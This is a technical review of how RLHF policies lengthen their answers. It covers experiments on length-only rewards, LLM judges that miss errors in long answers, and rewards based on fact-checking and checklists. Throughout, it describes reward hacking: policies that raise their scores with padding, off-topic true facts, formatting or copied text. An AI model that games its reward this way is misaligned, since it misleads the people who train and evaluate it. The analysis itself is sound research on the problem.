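General benchmarks can't replace testing a reward model by training a policy on it. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a reward model's benchmark result poorly predicted how useful it was in practice. Partly for this reason, they had each scorer choose among four answers, which is closer to best-of-N sampling. However, the four answers still came from other models, not from a policy trained on the score.

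### LLM judges and padded answers

Under the MT-Bench prompt that Lambert reprints, an LLM judge should reward detail but not length, so it has to work out which sentences add something useful. Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and found that most came from misidentifying the key points or failing to penalise irrelevant or incorrect material. A judge with these faults will often fail to penalise filler, even if it doesn't favour it.

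Judges also rarely call two answers equally good. Fan and colleagues tested seven models on pairs that annotators had called ties. GPT-4o recognised the most ties, but only 9.2% of the English ones and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. An answer and its padded copy contain the same facts, so if a judge nearly always picks a winner, a slight preference for longer or shorter text can decide the result. This may help explain why most of Soumik's judges favoured the padded answer in pairs that deserved a tie.

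Results also depend on how a developer asks a model to judge the answers. In Long-form RewardBench, GPT-4o had graded the answers against written criteria and scored the winning answer highest. When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4o all four answers and asked it to select the best, it picked the labelled winner for only 46.5% of the question-answering items. When it graded each answer separately without those criteria, its accuracy fell to 14.2%, which is worse than guessing. This was largely because it often gave several answers the same grade, and the benchmark counts a tie for first place as an error.

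Length can affect a judge even if the judge doesn't prefer long answers. Huang and colleagues tested this with 7,200 pairs of answers between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens long. About once per 1,000 tokens, they inserted a false or harmful statement into one answer and a true or harmless one at the same point in the other. The two answers were otherwise identical, so neither could win by being longer.

GPT-4o generally got worse at choosing the sound answer as the answers got longer, even though longer answers contained more errors. It missed errors in the middle most often. The standard reward model in the test was the Skywork model from the table of benchmarks. Its accuracy varied less with length, but it was better at catching errors near the end than near the beginning.

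A policy rewarded by a judge like GPT-4o could therefore benefit from length indirectly. If a false statement is less likely to lower the reward in a 6,000-token answer than in a 1,000-token one, the policy risks less by making unreliable claims in longer answers. A rewrite test that uses only correct answers would not detect this, because there are no errors for the judge to miss.

Replacing the judge with a standard reward model changes both which answers earn reward and how strongly length affects the reward. On the English pairs in LFQA-E, GPT-4o and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with each other no more often than expected by chance, although each agreed with the annotators more than half the time.

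## Training experiments on how much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023, revised 2024), Singhal and colleagues trained policies on three learned rewards and worked out how much of each gain in reward came from longer answers. They also trained policies on a reward that measured only length.

The researchers started from public SFT models based on Llama-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate reward model on each of three preference datasets: the WebGPT comparisons, 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange (called Stack), and 40,000 dialogue pairs from RLCD. They ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps of 64 answers each, then had the models answer 500 held-out questions per dataset. They compared pairs of models using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models such as GPT-4.

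Training raised the reward in all three settings, and the simulated annotators preferred the trained policies to the SFT models. Training also lengthened the answers, most on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of longer answers from other improvements with a measure they call non-length reward gain. They sorted answers from the SFT model and the trained policy by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the trained policy's. They averaged these differences over all bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

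A made-up example with only two bins shows how this works:

| Length of answer | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 90 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 200–219 tokens | 10 | 1.0 | 90 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| All | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.0 | +0.9 |

The overall average reward rises by 0.9, but answers of the same length gain only 0.1, or 11% of the total. The other 89% comes from moving most of the answers into the longer bin.

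The real figures were:

| Preferences | Tokens before | Tokens after | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2 |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is based on few answers, because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few length bins contained answers from both models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers shorter. The non-length share was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The decimals are unreliable, since another table in the paper implies a total gain of 0.70 on WebGPT, not 0.82.

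Stack's share is higher partly because the policy had little room to raise its reward through length. The models could write only about 256 tokens, and the SFT model already averaged 203. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

On WebGPT, answers were limited to 156 tokens during PPO training and 256 in the evaluation. The trained policy then averaged 230 tokens, well beyond the longest answer the reward model had scored during PPO. PPO had apparently taught the policy to keep writing, though nothing in that training showed whether the last 70 or so tokens would raise the reward.

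Non-length gain can also miss added information. Suppose training teaches a policy to add two correct facts to every answer, which takes 40 tokens. Each answer moves up two bins, where the method compares it with SFT answers that were already that long. If those contain just as many facts and earn the same reward, the non-length gain is zero, although readers get two more facts per answer. A low figure therefore shows that the reward rose mainly along with length, but not that the added words were uninformative.

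### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the length of the answer and $L$ is a target length, which the researchers set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, and answers of 78 and 234 tokens earn 0.5. A good explanation and a random string of the same length earn the same reward.

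As a simpler comparison, they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's average length in tokens and how often the simulated annotators preferred its answers to the SFT model's.

| Method | WebGPT tokens | WebGPT wins (%) | Stack tokens | Stack wins (%) | RLCD tokens | RLCD wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230 | 58 | 257 | 58 | 94 | 63 |
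| PPO, length-only reward | 118 | 56 | 252 | 59 | 98 | 64 |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 | 53 | 248 | 58 | 163 | 51 |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 | 48 | 249 | 57 | 117 | 52 |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. With 500 comparisons, sampling error is roughly 4 points in either direction, so the differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers were about half as long as those of the policy trained on the learned reward.

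The last row of the table shows that annotators did not just prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD shows the same pattern. PPO must have changed something besides length, even though the reward measured only length.

On Stack, by contrast, picking the longest of eight answers worked nearly as well as any kind of training. Length could therefore explain most of the improvement in win rate there, even though Stack had the highest non-length share of reward gain. The two results are compatible because reward gain is based on the reward model's scores and win rate on the annotators' choices. Training may have raised the scores on Stack through features that the annotators didn't care about.

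Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the unexpected improvement. A policy could reach the target length by repeating itself, but the SFT model rarely writes repetitive text, so the penalty for repetition would be large. A more descriptive answer can reach the same length with a smaller penalty, so the policy would learn to write longer answers that are still sensible.

The runs without a KL penalty fit this explanation on RLCD, where the win rate dropped from 64% to 51%. But those answers averaged 163 tokens, far above the target of 120, so they differed in length as well as in how closely they resembled the SFT model's writing. The win rate dropped by only 3 points on WebGPT and 1 point on Stack. The researchers present the explanation as a hypothesis, and it is still unconfirmed.

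### How the reward models came to follow length

Singhal and colleagues had the SFT models write eight answers to each question and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight. The correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Because all the answers in a set are to the same question, differences between easy and hard questions can't have produced these correlations.

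PPO does not lengthen answers by itself. The researchers also trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers, and PPO with that reward did not lengthen the answers. The correlation between length and reward was about −0.3 in this case, since a short refusal is often the safest response. The policy eventually produced strange text too, so this reward could still be exploited in other ways.

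The preference data favoured longer answers much less than the reward models did. Always choosing the longer answer would pick the winner in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models were right in 61.5%, 70% and 80% of test pairs, respectively. On WebGPT, the reward model was therefore only about 6 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

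A weak preference for longer answers in the data can still produce a strong correlation between length and reward score, because correlation measures how consistently the score follows length, not how far apart the scores are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a longer answer that scores 0.24 points higher has a 56% chance of being preferred. If a reward model learns this small advantage and little else, length will explain most of the variation in its scores. PPO can then exploit the advantage repeatedly, even though it is small.

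To see what the reward models had learned, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded the winning answer's score minus the losing answer's. For most pairs, this gap stayed near zero, so the models barely distinguished the two answers. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average gap and checked how often the longer answer had won in each group.

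The reward models' confidence followed length closely. When they were confident and right, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. Their confident mistakes were usually on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, so they had wrongly relied on length. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the lowest non-length gain. The researchers conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the preferred answer, may influence training disproportionately, while the model learns very little from most pairs.

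Part of the pattern would appear whatever caused the score to follow length, because the largest score gaps would still occur in pairs whose answers differ most in length. Training without the easy pairs is a better test of the explanation. The researchers kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had shown low confidence, roughly half of the data. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Easy pairs seem to explain a good part of the bias on Stack but little of it on the other two datasets.

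Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than those with 7 billion. DPO also lengthened answers in all three settings, for example from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO. They tripled the weight of the KL penalty. They rescaled the reward using its recent average and standard deviation. They replaced overlong answers in each batch, so that PPO would never reinforce them. Finally, they added a term to the reward that favours short answers:

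$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

$N$ is roughly the average length of the SFT model's answers, and $\sigma$ is the recent standard deviation of the reward. On WebGPT, where $N$ was 100, a 150-token answer loses half a standard deviation and a 50-token answer gains half.

They also changed the preference pairs in three ways. They applied the filter for low-confidence pairs. They added pairs in which a losing answer to the right question beats a winning answer to a different question, much as in Rosset and colleagues' relevance rule. Finally, they balanced the pairs by length, so that choosing the longer answer is right half the time. If the winner was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they dropped 100 of the 300, and they did the same for every other difference in length.

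The table shows win rates against standard PPO, so a figure above 50% means the change improved the answers. A dash means there is no result, usually because the reward failed to rise during training.

| Method | WebGPT tokens | WebGPT wins (%) | Stack tokens | Stack wins (%) | RLCD tokens | RLCD wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 100 | 42 | 203 | 42 | 59 | 37 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 50 | 257 | 50 | 94 | 50 |
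| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 45 | 250 | 45 | 97 | 43 |
| Rescaled reward | 128 | 49 | 249 | 46 | 82 | 41 |
| Long answers replaced | 127 | 48 | – | – | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | – | – | 72 | 44 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 | 44 | 244 | 44 | 97 | 50 |
| Off-topic losers added | 139 | 49 | 256 | 58 | 112 | 44 |
| Length-balanced pairs | – | – | 148 | 57 | 82 | 44 |

No change to PPO worked on every dataset. On WebGPT, several changes cut the average answer from 230 tokens to about 130 with almost no loss in win rate, so at least 100 tokens of the standard policy's answers did little to persuade the annotators. But every change still left the answers longer than the SFT model's. The length penalty stopped PPO from making progress on WebGPT and Stack, which the researchers take as a sign of how much the learned reward depended on length.

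Balancing the Stack pairs gave the best result. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time. If the annotators favoured longer answers at all, the real advantage was larger. PPO with a learned reward can therefore improve answers while shortening them.

The balanced reward model for Stack trained a better policy than the ordinary one but was less accurate on test pairs (61.9% compared with 70%), so choosing by accuracy would have meant rejecting it. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because the longer answer wins 59.6% of Stack pairs and the balanced model could no longer gain accuracy by favoring longer answers.

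On WebGPT, balancing reduced accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. Once length no longer helped, the reward model learned almost nothing from these noisy comparisons, although it also had fewer pairs to learn from. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation between score and length only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing makes length useless for predicting the winner, but a reward model may still learn to give higher scores for features that tend to come with length, such as a more elaborate explanation.

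Adding preference pairs with off-topic answers as the losers was the only change that reduced the correlation between reward and length in every setting without lowering accuracy. On WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35. But a weaker correlation on the SFT model's answers did not guarantee shorter answers from the trained policy. On Stack, the policy still wrote up to the length limit, and on RLCD it wrote more than the standard PPO policy did.

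### Longer answers and better answers

No people judged the answers, and the language models that produced the win rates may themselves favour length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and put more weight on their other measures. The 48% win rate for the longest WebGPT answers shows that the simulated annotators did not always prefer longer answers, but they could still have preferred the longer of two equally good answers.

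Nobody counted facts either, so the study doesn't show how much of the added text was padding. The paper prints a few answers from before and after training, and these give mixed evidence. One question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gave one reason, muscle memory, in 29 words. The trained policy wrote about 175 words. It added that some medical conditions cause movement at night and that treatment can help, which is true and somewhat relevant. It also falsely claimed that people remain "upright while sleeping" and that most adults find it uncomfortable or painful to move in their sleep.

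Another question asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options for most of a paragraph. The change to a correct choice has nothing to do with length, though it could also be luck because the answers were randomly sampled.

The starting models may have written such short answers that added length was unusually valuable. On WebGPT, the SFT model's answers averaged 100 tokens, while the answers annotators had compared averaged 169. A policy that starts this way may be leaving out useful material, in which case writing more is a sensible way to improve. The same reward could have a different effect on a current chatbot that already writes several hundred words.

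Later papers sometimes claim more than the experiments support. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* attributes most of RLHF's effect on helpfulness to length, and treats the length-only reward as the clearest precedent for its own argument. But the length-only policy beat longer answers from its own starting model, so length can't be the only thing that improved. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity among the most common forms of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Whether these policies were reward hacking depends on how much information the extra tokens carried.

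### Newer reward models

The reward models in *A Long Way to Go* were weak even for their time, and the correlation between reward and length varies. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports correlations of only 0.18 to 0.39 for three reward models on HH-RLHF dialogues. More recent training experiments use much better reward models, but none of those described below calculated non-length reward gain or trained a policy on length alone, so they test the 2023 conclusions only indirectly.

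Answers still grow longer in many training experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), standard PPO pushed answers towards the maximum length the model could generate. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that plain GRPO roughly doubled answer length, and that a version with a length penalty performed about as well.

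*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) suggests that keeping the reward model fixed is one cause of longer answers. Its reward model learns to distinguish expert answers from the policy's. When the researchers froze this model during training, the policy's answers kept getting longer and eventually differed in length from the experts' by about 950 to 990 tokens on average. When they kept updating it on the policy's latest answers, the difference was 130 to 170 tokens. An updated reward model can learn that overlong answers come from the policy and stop rewarding the extra length. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with updates won 84.2% of the time.

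*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a learned reward can now do more than lengthen answers. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 chat prompts, using PPO and a recent Skywork reward model. They used no KL penalty to limit how far the model moved from its starting point. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.3% to 61.2%, while its median answer grew only 9%, from 668 to 729 tokens.

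Some of that rise has little to do with which answers the reward model scores highly. Qwen3-4B-Base could not reliably follow instructions before this training, and a quarter of its answers on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, ran to the length limit. Training it on maths problems, with a reward only for correct final answers, brought it to 29.9% on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, a starting point closer to Singhal and colleagues' design. Training the Llama model with the reward model raised its adjusted win rate from 20.8% to 35.1%, while training it with rewards for correct answers raised the rate to only about 23%.

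Length still contributed to the win rates. The chat-trained Qwen policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 68.8%, nearly 8 points above the adjusted figure. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for length and formatting lowered its win rate from 79.4% to 77.0%. Its median answer there grew from 613 to 970 tokens, but the mean fell from 1,444 to 1,062 because the policy had stopped running on to the length limit. The mean alone would therefore wrongly suggest that training shortened the typical answer.

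The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the judge. The adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 61.2% with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge and 21.9% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the chat-trained policy led with both. The policy's accuracy on 500 competition maths problems, a more reassuring measure because it needs no judge, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, and its solutions stayed close to their original length. Yin and colleagues did not include a length-only run, which would show how much of this improvement any reward could have produced.

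A better reward model can lead to shorter answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared a reward model trained on people's written feedback with one trained only on which answer won. The policy trained with the first model wrote shorter answers and won by an average of 13 percentage points across four LLM judges.

Length is harder to interpret in current models because many of them reason at length before they answer. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open reasoning model, output grew quickly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning, which was not part of the reward model's input. The reward therefore can't have directly favoured longer reasoning. The extra reasoning may have helped the final answer, or it may simply not have lowered the reward.

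In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against a Skywork reward model, using a method related to GRPO. The model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 20.5 to 32.0, while its output grew from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. When they also gave a bonus to the shorter of the good answers, the score was 32.3 at 2,845 tokens, fewer than before training. The higher score therefore didn't require extra tokens, but these counts include reasoning, so they don't show how long the answers themselves became.

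Most of the improvement came from creative writing, where the score nearly tripled, as graded by an LLM judge. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise, checkable instructions, the score fell from 29.2 to 26.9. A larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, dropped from 53.0 to 40.1 on IFBench while its average score rose by 17 points.

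## Training experiments with rewards for information content

An overall preference score doesn't show whether an answer scored well because of new facts or extra words, so several research teams have instead rewarded specific qualities, such as how many of an answer's claims are true or how much of the available evidence it covers. Most of these rewards can still favor longer answers, and a policy can also increase its reward by adding true facts that the user didn't ask for.

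### Scoring several qualities separately

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced the single preference score with three reward models, each trained on one kind of error. Annotators marked the errors in answers that a small language model, T5-large, gave to ambiguous factual questions, using passages that contained the correct answers. The three kinds of error were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information.

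The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to every sub-sentence, a stretch of text that ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of the sentence. The factual model does the same for whole sentences, and the completeness model gives the whole answer one score. Leaving out the KL penalty, the total reward is

$$R = w_1(g_1 - b_1) + w_2(g_2 - b_2) + w_3 C$$

Here $g_1$ and $b_1$ are the numbers of sub-sentences that the relevance model passes and fails, $g_2$ and $b_2$ are the numbers of sentences that the factual model passes and fails, and $C$ is the completeness score. The standard weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

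Because this reward adds up over the answer, length can raise it. A relevant and accurate sentence without commas adds 0.8 points, before any change in completeness. A true but irrelevant one still adds 0.2, since it gains 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for irrelevance. If a comma splits the irrelevant sentence in two, it costs 0.1 points instead. The relevance weight therefore determines how well off-topic truths pay. Wu and colleagues trained policies with three different relevance weights and scored the answers with the same reward models:

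| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences passed as relevant (%) | Sentences passed as accurate (%) | Completeness score | Length compared with standard weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7 | 76.0 | −0.23 | 76 |
| 0.3 (standard) | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.14 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 | 86.0 | 0.24 | 111 |

With a lower relevance weight, the policy drew more on the passages, which made its answers longer, more accurate and more complete but less relevant. Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer than with all three reward models, and the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual model, it tended to answer directly, ignore the passages and make things up. Without the completeness model, its answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information.

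A policy trained with all three reward models at the standard weights wrote answers only about 5% longer than the SFT model's. Wu and colleagues also trained a policy on ordinary preferences from the same annotators, and it wrote more irrelevant and repetitive text than the SFT model. On 200 questions, people judged the three-reward policy's answer more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They rated its overall quality higher in 30.5% of cases and lower in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

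Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used a formula instead of learned reward models, to see which simple features could reproduce the effect of a strong learned reward. For open-ended questions, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of words}}{100} \times \text{share of distinct trigrams} \times \text{relevance}$$

A trigram is a run of three words, so repetition lowers the second factor. The third factor is the similarity between question and answer, as measured by a text-retrieval model. The reward is proportional to length, so an answer twice as long earns twice the reward unless it repeats itself or drifts off topic. Questions with constrained answers, such as how many films a series has, use a different formula that replaces length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer.

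Kim and Seo trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on questions from HH-RLHF, adding one factor at a time. They also trained policies on two learned reward models, UltraRM and StarlingRM. The win rates come from AlpacaEval and are not adjusted for length.

| Reward | Average tokens | Win rate (%) | Relevant sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 126 | 15.9 | 85.9 |
| Length | 351 | 16.9 | 76.5 |
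| Length and non-repetition | 285 | 20.3 | 81.6 |
| Length, non-repetition and relevance | 305 | 23.2 | 84.8 |
| Same, with separate formula for constrained answers | 243 | 23.4 | 85.1 |
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 213 | 28.0 | 83.1 |
| StarlingRM, 34 billion parameters | 220 | 29.1 | 85.3 |

When Kim and Seo rewarded length alone, answers became nearly three times as long, but the win rate barely improved. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward had done much better, but it set a target length and they trained for at most a few hundred steps, while Kim and Seo set no target and trained for up to 5,000. StarlingRM, which Kim and Seo used to measure quality, gave the length-only policy's answers higher scores for the first 1,000 steps and lower ones after that. A length reward may therefore improve answers at first and then make them worse.

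The non-repetition and relevance factors penalize padding with repeated or off-topic text, but the open-ended formula doesn't check facts. A fluent, on-topic answer that is false can score as high as a true one of the same length. The experiment therefore shows how well rewarding length works with some safeguards, but it doesn't show how to reward information. Training with either learned reward model produced shorter answers and higher win rates than training with any version of the formula, so both models must have rewarded something besides length, non-repetition and relevance.

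The separate formula for constrained answers had a clearer benefit. In a second experiment, Kim and Seo tested the policies on language tasks with set answers. The SFT model and the policy trained with the full formula both scored 34.9. Training on length alone reduced the score to 7.4, and training on StarlingRM reduced it to 17.3. A policy that learns to elaborate on everything can apparently lose the ability to answer briefly when a task requires it.

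### Comparing answers with known good ones

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, reward correct answers more when they are more specific or more complete. "The United States" is a correct answer to the question of where Barack Obama was born, but "Honolulu" is more informative, and the name of the hospital more informative still. Their training data sort the correct answers to each question into levels, with the most informative at level 1. The reward is

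$$R = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{j} & \text{for a correct answer at level } j \\ 0 & \text{for declining to answer} \\ -1 & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

When a question asks for a list and four items are correct, naming all four earns a reward of 1, three earns 0.71, two earns 0.58 and one earns 0.5. Any wrong item makes the reward −1. If three items are certain to be right, adding a fourth therefore raises the expected reward only if it is at least 85% likely to be right, which discourages padding the list with guesses.

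This calculation applies to PPO, which Cohen and colleagues used only on their smallest model. They trained the others with DPO, which in its usual form depends only on which of two answers received the higher reward. Before using either method, they tuned each model on answers one level more informative than its own, or on an admission of ignorance if its own answer was wrong.

The training set has 3,000 questions. Training with a reward for information content raised Llama-3.1-8B's informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2 on GRANOLA QA, a benchmark of answers with different levels of detail. Training it to imitate the most informative answers raised the score to 58.0. On one set of list questions, the share of correct items that the model found rose from 8.9% to 17.4%, while the share of its listed items that were correct barely changed.

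The negative reward also taught the model to decline more often. Before training, it answered 53.5 of every 100 trivia questions correctly and the rest wrongly. Afterwards, it answered about 47 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declined the other 33. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but the model withheld some answers it had previously got right.

The reward has no term for length, and a more informative answer to a list question is always longer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes and found that in 13% the answer was much longer than the original model's. They suspect that the model had learned to treat longer answers as more informative. The expected answers are names or lists, so the results may not apply to answers of several paragraphs, where nobody can write out every correct answer in advance.

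Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, apply a looser comparison to longer answers. Their scorer, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters and takes a reference answer followed by the policy's answer as input. They trained it on 19,000 individually rated answers, rather than preference pairs, to predict a quality rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–1.

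Li and colleagues used PrefBERT in GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Reddit questions, general instructions and requests for longer documents. They trained the same model on GRM-Llama-3B, a standard reward model that scores answers without a reference. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Policy | Average words | GPT-4 rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
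| Trained on PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Trained on GRM-Llama-3B | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

GPT-4 rated the two trained policies almost equally, but people much preferred the one with shorter answers. By the 60th training step, the policy trained on GRM-Llama-3B was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens. Annotators found its answers verbose and incomplete, perhaps because some stopped at the limit. Not all preference-trained reward models lengthen answers this much. With a newer one, Yin and colleagues' policy lengthened its median answer by only 9%.

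The human ratings may not be fully reliable. The four annotators were also authors of the paper, and although they didn't see the models' names, a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is also lower than its ratings on all three kinds of question (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so it can't be their average.

The ratings don't show that PrefBERT's policy gave more information either. Li and colleagues examined 26 answers that annotators had preferred to the original model's and found improvements mainly in following instructions, tone and fluency. The trained policy also used formatting such as headings and lists in 81% of its answers, up from 29%. A policy could exploit this kind of scorer by imitating the look of a good reference answer. PrefBERT has no separate length term or fact check to prevent this, although a reference of ordinary length may discourage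 very long answers.

### Checking claims against evidence

Counting true claims comes closer to measuring information, but it creates new opportunities for a policy to game the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used an automatic checker called VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and compares each with web search results. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, its reward is

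$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is close to factual precision, the share of claims that are correct. The second rewards detail, but each further fact adds less than the one before. In the third, $J$ is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

A policy rewarded only for precision can earn a high reward by making very few claims. The detail term counters this but encourages irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reward includes the judge's verdict to keep such answers from scoring well.

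Adding correct but irrelevant facts can raise an answer's precision as well as its detail. Suppose 20 of an answer's 40 claims are correct, which gives a first term of 0.49. Adding 20 easy, correct claims about the wider subject raises it to 0.66, a larger gain than the 0.1 from the judge's approval. If 30 of the 40 claims were already correct, adding 10 such claims would raise the term by only 0.05. The judge's verdict therefore has more influence once the policy is fairly accurate.

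Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 synthetic questions, first on examples and then with GRPO. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
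| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The policy with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained many general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the judge's verdict to the reward raised the win rate above 50% and slightly lowered precision. Increasing the weight on detail then brought the win rate back below 50%, even though the answers contained 88% more correct claims than the original model's.

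Their main model was trained with only the precision and judge terms, and no term for detail, but it still made more correct claims than the original model. The extra 1 in the denominator of the precision term may have helped. With no errors, an answer with one correct claim gets a precision term of 0.5, while an answer with ten gets 0.91, so a policy can increase its reward by adding claims that are likely to be correct.

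The main model is the best evidence in these experiments that a reward can add information without padding. Its correct claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer while its total claims fell from about 46 to 40. But Chen and colleagues did not adjust the win rates for length, and no humans checked the claims. They used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, with different language models inside it, so the main model may partly have learned what VeriScore tends to accept.

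Matching training pairs for length was not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO on pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 10%, using the more accurate answer as the preferred one. Its precision was 67.8%, about the same as the main model's, but it won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model.

VeriScore checks the claims an answer makes but can't tell what it leaves out. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address omissions with a checklist. Their method, RioRAG, retrieves web pages about a question, extracts short factual statements called nuggets, and merges them into one list. Rosset and colleagues' thoroughness rule also combined several sources, but produced a winning answer and not a list of facts to check. The basic reward is the share of the checklist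 that the policy's answer covers:

$$s = \frac{\text{nuggets covered by the answer}}{\text{nuggets on the checklist}}$$

A true statement that isn't on the checklist earns nothing, so facts about immigration law would not help unless they were on the list. The list is the weak point, because if the extraction step includes marginal details from the web pages, the policy earns as much for repeating them as for stating the main point. False statements don't lower the share of nuggets covered, and a policy could cover many nuggets by copying long passages.

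To discourage long answers, Wang and colleagues reduce the reward once an answer's length $l$ exceeds a threshold $l_0$:

$$r = s \cdot \exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{l - l_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right]$$

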